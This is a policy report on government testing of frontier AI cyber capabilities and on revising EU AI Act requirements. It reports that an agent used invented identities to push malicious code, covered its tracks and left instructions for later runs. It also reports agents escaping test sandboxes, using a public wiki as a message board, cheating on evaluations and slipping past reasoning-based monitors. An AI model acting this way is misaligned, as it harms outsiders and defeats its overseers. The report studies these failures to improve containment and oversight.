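AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Testers repeat each test because results vary from run to run, and they limit the time and computing power available. These limits can determine whether an attack succeeds. In AISI's hardest test of 2026, the median successful attack by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped every run after a day, at least half of those successes would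 have counted as failures.

Testers also have to read the records of each run, because a model that finds a shortcut can score well without having the ability being tested. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Once the work is finished, AISI publishes a summary and often a technical report. No official has to act on the findings. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards.

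CAISI's findings are likely to go to the White House. Around April 2026, the commerce secretary invited the president's science policy director and the national cyber director to co-manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House will report to both directors. This could get worrying results to people with power faster, but it adds to the concern about political interference.

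The institutes have begun to agree on methods. In July 2026, ten members of an international network, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, completed their first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would make it easier for one government to repeat another's test, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

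### Cyber tests from April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, poorly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model averaged 16.

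*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six on the 32-step hack could be luck. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the model had improved.

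AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped to build it, and the government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak route that AISI had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

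| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent (the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval). GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

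Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. A test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them, so a unit has to keep staff working on the next test while the current one is still useful.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, although it had automated security controls. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models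 had less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That description is fair for attacks that start from a foothold, because better tools or more time could only improve the models' performance, but less so for attacks from outside, because the setup error let the models skip part of that work. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

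OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". AISI concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second criterion.

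This was useful confirmation, but OpenAI had already given its model the highest rating. Government testing would matter more if a developer rated a model too low, and Zero Energy has not yet produced such a case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other developers' models. AISI also had to use OpenAI's threshold, so its agreement shows that OpenAI applied its own rule correctly, but not whether the rule is strict enough.

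Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different networks and may mean different things by "hardened". The extra starting access at Zero Energy could also explain part of the difference. An official who had seen only one of these results could have been misled, which is a good reason to commission more than one test of an important ability.

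### Whether developers change anything

OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help after AISI tested the pre-release version. It also vets users who want broader access, and only approved security specialists can use the version that refuses fewer requests. Outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's test added. The timing is consistent with AISI having influenced the launch, but OpenAI had its own evidence that the model was dangerous, and a "Critical" rating would have called for stronger safeguards anyway.

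The link is clearer at Anthropic. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced changes the company had made over the previous month. It attributed the problems to poor operational security and to two faults in the model, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI's finding was only part of the reason for the changes, because Anthropic was also responding to three incidents it had found in its own evaluations.

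NCSC also used the Zero Energy result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. This advice may reduce harm from hacking as much as changing one model would, since other developers' models will probably gain the same abilities.

AISI's recent conduct gives some evidence that a unit can depend on developers for access without softening its findings. On 28 September it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later, OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Anthropic also kept working with AISI after the August disclosure. Two companies over one autumn are a small sample, and outsiders cannot see findings that AISI chose not to publish.

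### A test that reached real people

The incident behind that disclosure began on 25 July 2026. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

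In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used.

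The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had by then been active for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

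AISI accepted part of the blame. It had allowed internet access so agents could download tools, had switched off the safeguards, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to treat exceeding its limits as the only way to solve the task. This explains only some of the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

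Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the main facts, including the nine runs, and notes that AISI had intentionally opened the internet connection. The company still called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point in the record where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.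 With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

Five other models also frequently attacked when their own answers indicated that attacking would cause harm, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. An honest mistake therefore cannot fully explain what happened in July.

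Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments for that reason. It also reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

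### Authorisation, containment and reporting inside a testing unit

Before July, AISI's cyber testers had internet access by default. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access each time. A unit could go further by making every such permission expire when a more capable model arrives and having someone outside the testing team decide whether to renew it. The people running a test want realistic conditions and have a deadline to meet, so they are not the best judges of the risk to people outside it.

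Instructing the model not to cause harm helps but is not enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Operators would normally put this instruction in the model's main instructions, where it might work better, but a unit can't rely on that. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

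Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but an outside partner had accidentally given them one by misconfiguring the test environment. Outsiders were also exposed when AISI opened a connection on purpose. Before each run, a unit therefore needs to check what an agent can actually reach rather than rely on the test plan.

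AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October, when it resumed most of its work, it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. A unit legally required to test every model before release would have had to either miss its deadlines or use a set-up it no longer trusted.

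AISI had promised closer checks on its tasks before the setup error at Zero Energy in November, but the new checks did not catch it. This time the models had no internet access, so the mistake made the result harder to interpret but endangered nobody. Testers will keep making configuration errors, and a second barrier, such as blocking internet access, limits the harm each one can do.

Live monitoring can fail if it relies on what a model writes about its intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Monitors that check an agent's actions, such as creating an account on a public website, are harder to mislead this way.

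AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before that, it told GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted others affected. The reporting duties in New York and California fall on developers, so a government tester has to adopt a similar rule itself. The tester should also search old records. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

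AISI had a stake in the outcome of its own investigation. It described the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", which was generous because agents in the test had been contacting strangers. Outside review is the obvious remedy. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of each other's researchers read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is giving them to METR for an independent review. METR also works with the developers, so a permanent arrangement would need a reviewer with fewer ties to the field, perhaps the body that already investigates security failures elsewhere in government.

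## How requirements are written, explained and revised

AISI can retire a test that has become too easy as soon as it has a harder one. A legal requirement is slower to change, partly because developers need to know what they must do before officials can fairly punish them for not doing it. The EU has tried to avoid this delay by keeping the law general and putting most of the detail in documents that are easier to revise.

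### From a legal duty to an instruction

The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, secure the model, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". An engineer can't tell from this which tests to run or how many days the company has to report an incident. The Commission's guidelines help companies work out whether the duties apply to them. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice, they clarify when a model counts as general-purpose, when it has systemic risk and which company is its provider. The Code describes how to comply.

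The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) replaces "undue delay" with deadlines that engineers can follow and officials can check. A developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

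Technical standards may eventually replace parts of the Code, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month. The delay puts developers at a legal disadvantage because only a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, creates a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, officials start by assuming that a company following the standard complies. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but under the safety chapter it is not "conclusive evidence".

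Standards for other kinds of AI suggest a long wait. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request.

The European Commission also has to explain the Code. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on one commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report analyses the commitment's wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. The checklist is useful to compliance teams, but it came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to issue fines.

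### Thirteen drafters and 1,400 participants

The AI Office invited people to help write the Code on 30 July 2024. More than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, copyright holders and member states took part. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted it over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The European Commission explained at the start that participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

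The experts finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act and 23 days before developers' duties began to apply. Few companies could have reorganised their safety work in that time, though the main developers had seen the earlier drafts.

This procedure partly addresses Hadfield and Clark's complaint that industry engineers dominate the committees that write standards. Developers could comment on the text but did not write it. They still had influence, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign it. Two of the experts who led the drafting, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the Scientific Panel. If the panel advises on a revision, they will remember the reason for each clause, but they will also be judging their own work.

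### What the safety chapter asks for

The chapter contains ten commitments, which apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. Most of them depend on a framework that each developer writes and must then follow. The framework must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

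Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and releases it only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess it again, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary. As in California, the developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk, but here it has to justify that standard to officials who can examine the model themselves.

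The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report, which includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples may notice a badly designed test that a summary would hide. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the office sees its test results.

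After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions give outside researchers much of what Uuk wanted the Commission to secure for its own evaluators. They do not apply to a model that the developer can show is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

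### Requirements that adjust without a rewrite

Samwald and colleagues tried to write the chapter so that its requirements would keep up with the technology without revision. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. Developers' obligations therefore rise when researchers invent a better test. But a developer may not know that its methods have become outdated until officials object. In the inspection model, penalising compliant developers by mistake weakens deterrence, and a vague standard makes such mistakes more likely.

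The chapter also requires a developer to review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works. The developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the safety case, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The chapter lists further post-training as one example of such a change, so a signatory that used it to turn a model into a much better reasoner, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1, could not rely on the old report.

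One self-adjusting clause instead loosens requirements as downloadable models improve. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. But on AISI's cyber tests, open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. If the same gap held for other abilities, the Code could stop requiring developers to protect a closed model within about half a year of its release.

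### Who signed and what signing earns

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. The total is lower than the 27 reported in September 2025. Some companies may have withdrawn, or the list may be incomplete, since signatures can take time to appear.

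Meta refused to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the US administration had criticised (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules overreach (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

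Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show in other ways that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. According to Bertuzzi, observers expected signatories to receive smaller fines.

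The Code is therefore less voluntary than it looks, since even Meta may have to explain itself by reference to a document it rejected. The Commission says that the Code creates no new duties and that officials need more detail from a company whose methods they don't know. That is reasonable for the first few requests. But if a non-signatory had fully explained equally good methods and still received more requests than a signatory, the extra requests would start to look like a punishment for not signing.

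Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign each updated version. A company that dislikes an update can refuse it and accept closer scrutiny instead. This limits how quickly the AI Office can tighten the Code, because a version that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected would have little effect. The office has more freedom to interpret the existing text, because signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with the office's guidance. It can therefore clarify a vague term without asking them to sign again.

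### A year of duties without fines

The Commission promised that, in the year between the start of developers' duties and the start of enforcement, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment, and would help them comply. The questions and answers say the office "will not" consider such companies to have broken their commitments, but the FAQ is less firm, saying it will "not necessarily" do so.

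Most of the support came through informal contact. Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the start of enforcement, the taskforce was still discussing how to implement specific safety and copyright measures (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026)).

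A trial year makes sense because developers may admit problems more readily when they can't be fined, and officials learn which instructions are unclear before anyone goes to court over them. But the office had little leverage over a developer that did the minimum. When Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, the Commission could not have fined any developer for a poor assessment of cyber risk.

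It is hard to tell how far the year changed developers' behaviour. On 31 July, two days before the fines became possible, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. The timing suggests that approaching enforcement focused attention on the Code, but a company's comparison of its own practices with the Code is weak evidence that it follows those practices. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison, because signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

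In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Ways to revise the requirements

The AI Office says it will review the Code at least every two years, and may update it in response to new technology, changes in risk or experience with the Act. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. A thorough revision could then take many months, since the original took almost a year to write.

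The Commission revises the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a different procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it brings more ordinary models above it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk, so it doesn't have to change the threshold for every exception.

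Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve any change to the Act's main duties.

New York's general rulemaking law gives the public at least 60 days to comment on rules proposed by DIGIT, though an agency can adopt a temporary emergency rule immediately. California gave its administration less freedom. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature decides. Under SB 53, the department should prefer simple definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training.

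| Route | Who decides | Trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | AI Office, with signatories free to refuse | New technology, changed risks, experience with the Act | Review at least every two years, then redrafting |
| EU computing threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Better algorithms or hardware | Drafting, then three to six months |
| Review of the AI Act | Parliament and Council, after a Commission report | The calendar | Full report by August 2029, then legislation |
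| New York rules | DIGIT | The office's own judgment | Drafting, then at least 60 days |
| California definitions | Legislature, after a recommendation | Technical developments, research and standards | Yearly from January 2027, then legislation |

These times can be compared with the pace of progress in AISI's cyber tests. An AI model first took over AISI's small, poorly defended network in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardened one seven months later, in November. The two years between reviews of the Code are more than three times as long as that interval, and the three years from April 2026 to the report on the whole Act are about five times as long. Only New York's office could comfortably propose and finish a rule within seven months, and nobody has yet seen how fast DIGIT works.

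A requirement can remain adequate despite rapid progress, however. The Code already covered large-scale cyberattacks and required developers to define a capability level above the one they had reached. Developers needed new tests and safeguards in 2026, but the AI Office could demand them without amending the Code. A kind of danger that the drafters had not listed would be harder to deal with, although the Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks.

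### Planned adaptation in older regulators

Governments often promise to review a rule and do not follow through. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American regulators that had kept such promises. They called a programme planned adaptation (or planned adaptive regulation) only if the government had committed in advance to re-examining an existing rule from scratch and had made a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review.

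They started with 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and kept five. Six of those they rejected were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, which they could not confirm anyone had carried out. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects. Others had gathered evidence but not used it to change rules. For instance, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

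Air pollution regulation is the fullest example. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, outside experts check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. For fine particles, Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. Regulators first measured visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more harm. Across the six pollutants, some limits became tighter and others looser, which suggests that the reviews were not just a way to add burdens.

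The EPA still missed its deadlines, and it began several of the reviews only after opponents sued. A developer or campaign group would find it harder to sue over a late review of the Code, because the AI Office made the two-year promise itself and the Act tells it to encourage reviews only "as appropriate".

In aviation, reviews follow accidents instead of a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s, after a controversy over cargo doors that failed on DC-10 aircraft. The NTSB has since made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

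The other three programmes were weaker. Doctors had little incentive to report side effects of newly approved drugs, since reporting them meant doubting a treatment they had chosen. Panels of scientists used to update the official guidelines for human and animal nutrition regularly, but did so only occasionally once steady government funding ended.

All five programmes kept the people who assess the evidence apart from those who decide on the rule. In the programmes whose origins McCray and colleagues examined, the push came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. Agencies gave understandable reasons for resisting: revisions cost money, reversals look weak, and it may seem unfair to enforce a rule that could soon be relaxed. McCray and colleagues also argue that a scheduled review creates demand for research, because nobody has much reason to study a question that officials regard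 as closed.

The survey is informal and covers only the United States. It shows that planned adaptation is possible but rare. It doesn't compare programmes that used planned adaptation with similar ones that didn't, so it can't show how much the practice improved safety.

The EU's Code meets both conditions on paper. It promises reviews and provides a steady supply of evidence for them by requiring model reports to describe changes that affect systemic risk, such as new ways to improve capabilities or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. The AI Office has also begun to take stock of the technology. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it briefed an advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But the AI Office both oversees the Code and prepares the assessment of whether it is working, and these roles should be separate. The Scientific Panel could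 take over the assessment if somebody paid for its time, and the decline of the nutrition reviews shows why the money should be in the budget before the review is due.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU made its first large revision of the AI Act before the scheduled report. The Commission proposed this revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gave the AI Office new powers over finished products and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Rules that were due to apply from 2 August 2026 now apply from December 2027, and those due in August 2027 now apply from August 2028. Developers' duties for general-purpose models did not change.

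The European Parliament and Council presented the delay as a lesson from experience. They said compliance had become "heavier than expected" because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check products were late. The missed deadlines support this explanation. Companies could hardly follow standards that did not exist, and enforcing the original date would have punished them for delays they did not cause.

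Politics probably also shaped the result. Lawmakers described part of the package as a way to improve competitiveness, and they mainly cited evidence about the cost of complying, not about how much harm the postponed rules would have prevented. Negotiators had hoped to agree in April 2026 but disagreed over AI in regulated products, and the approaching August deadline then put pressure on them to finish (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The law took effect six days before the first postponed rules would have applied.

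The history of the delay helps to separate the two explanations. The original proposal, as Christoph described it, tied the postponement to evidence of whether the standards and checking bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law sets fixed dates instead. These help companies to plan, which is a legitimate reason for the change, but the rules will now start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready, even though the lack of standards was used to justify the delay.

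Relaxing the duty on AI literacy is harder to defend as learning from experience. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Lawmakers cited complaints from companies and data on the burden, especially for small firms. Those are good reasons to make the rule easier to follow, but they don't show whether employees had become better at using AI safely, which was the rule's purpose.

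Pressure can also make rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared on the platform (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Lawmakers acted within six months, much faster than any scheduled review would have allowed, probably because of public anger. They could also point to the spread of the images as evidence.

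The United States had criticised the Code, but the Omnibus did not change the duties underlying it. This is evidence against the view that the EU was simply giving way to foreign pressure, although European companies had more to gain from a delay to the rules on high-risk products.

### Quick updates and predictable rules

Developers have to plan training runs and safety work months ahead, and a requirement that changes halfway through can waste both. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing. A regular schedule eases this problem because companies know when a change may come. For this reason, a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, published alongside the Code, called for the Commission to issue updates at a regular interval, such as every two years.

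Two years is a sensible interval for revising the structure of the Code, such as which reports developers write and who receives them. Lists of tests and dangerous capabilities go out of date sooner. An office could revise those lists every six months without changing the rest, much as the EPA kept its review procedure while it changed the size of the particles it measured. Signatories might accept this more easily if they agreed in advance which parts the office could change without asking them to sign again.

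Companies also need time to adapt, and one of the Code's rules offers a template. A developer may skip some of the work on a new model by comparing it with an older one that has proved safe. If the older model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or do the full assessment. Six months is generous but harmless for paperwork, but it is risky for a model that can break into hardened networks, because the whole advance from April to November 2026 took only slightly longer. The AI Office would do better to deal with such a model directly, using its powers to order safeguards or restrict sales, and revise the general requirement afterwards.

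## The European Union's first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce developers' duties. By early December there had been no formal evaluation, order or fine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January.

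### Requests to more than thirty developers

The date of the first requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. Other reports say only that the requests went out at the end of August. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't answer, although the requests' title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional.

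Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. He took the requests as a sign that the office now expected developers to have worked out which duties applied to them, written the necessary documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

More than 30 companies worldwide received a request, according to MLex (2026). The Commission lists only 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, so some recipients were probably not full signatories.

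*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two sets of questions, one about safety and security and the other about copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the copyright questions were meant especially for developers that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Directing questions mainly at companies outside informal contact gives developers a good reason to talk to officials. It may also let a developer put off formal questions, and the risk of a fine for a misleading answer, by staying on friendly terms.

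Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the recipients differently in October, saying the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both descriptions could be right if the safety and copyright questions went to different companies.

Virkkunen listed three safety topics: security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Officials could not have learned much about any of these topics by testing a model already on sale, so documents were a sensible place to start.

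### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July.

By then the public knew about both incidents. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the OpenAI incident with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could have commented publicly before 2 August, even though it could not yet demand documents.

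A third case had a clearer connection to the EU. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki from the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks, and the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Unless the Commission publishes the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was late.

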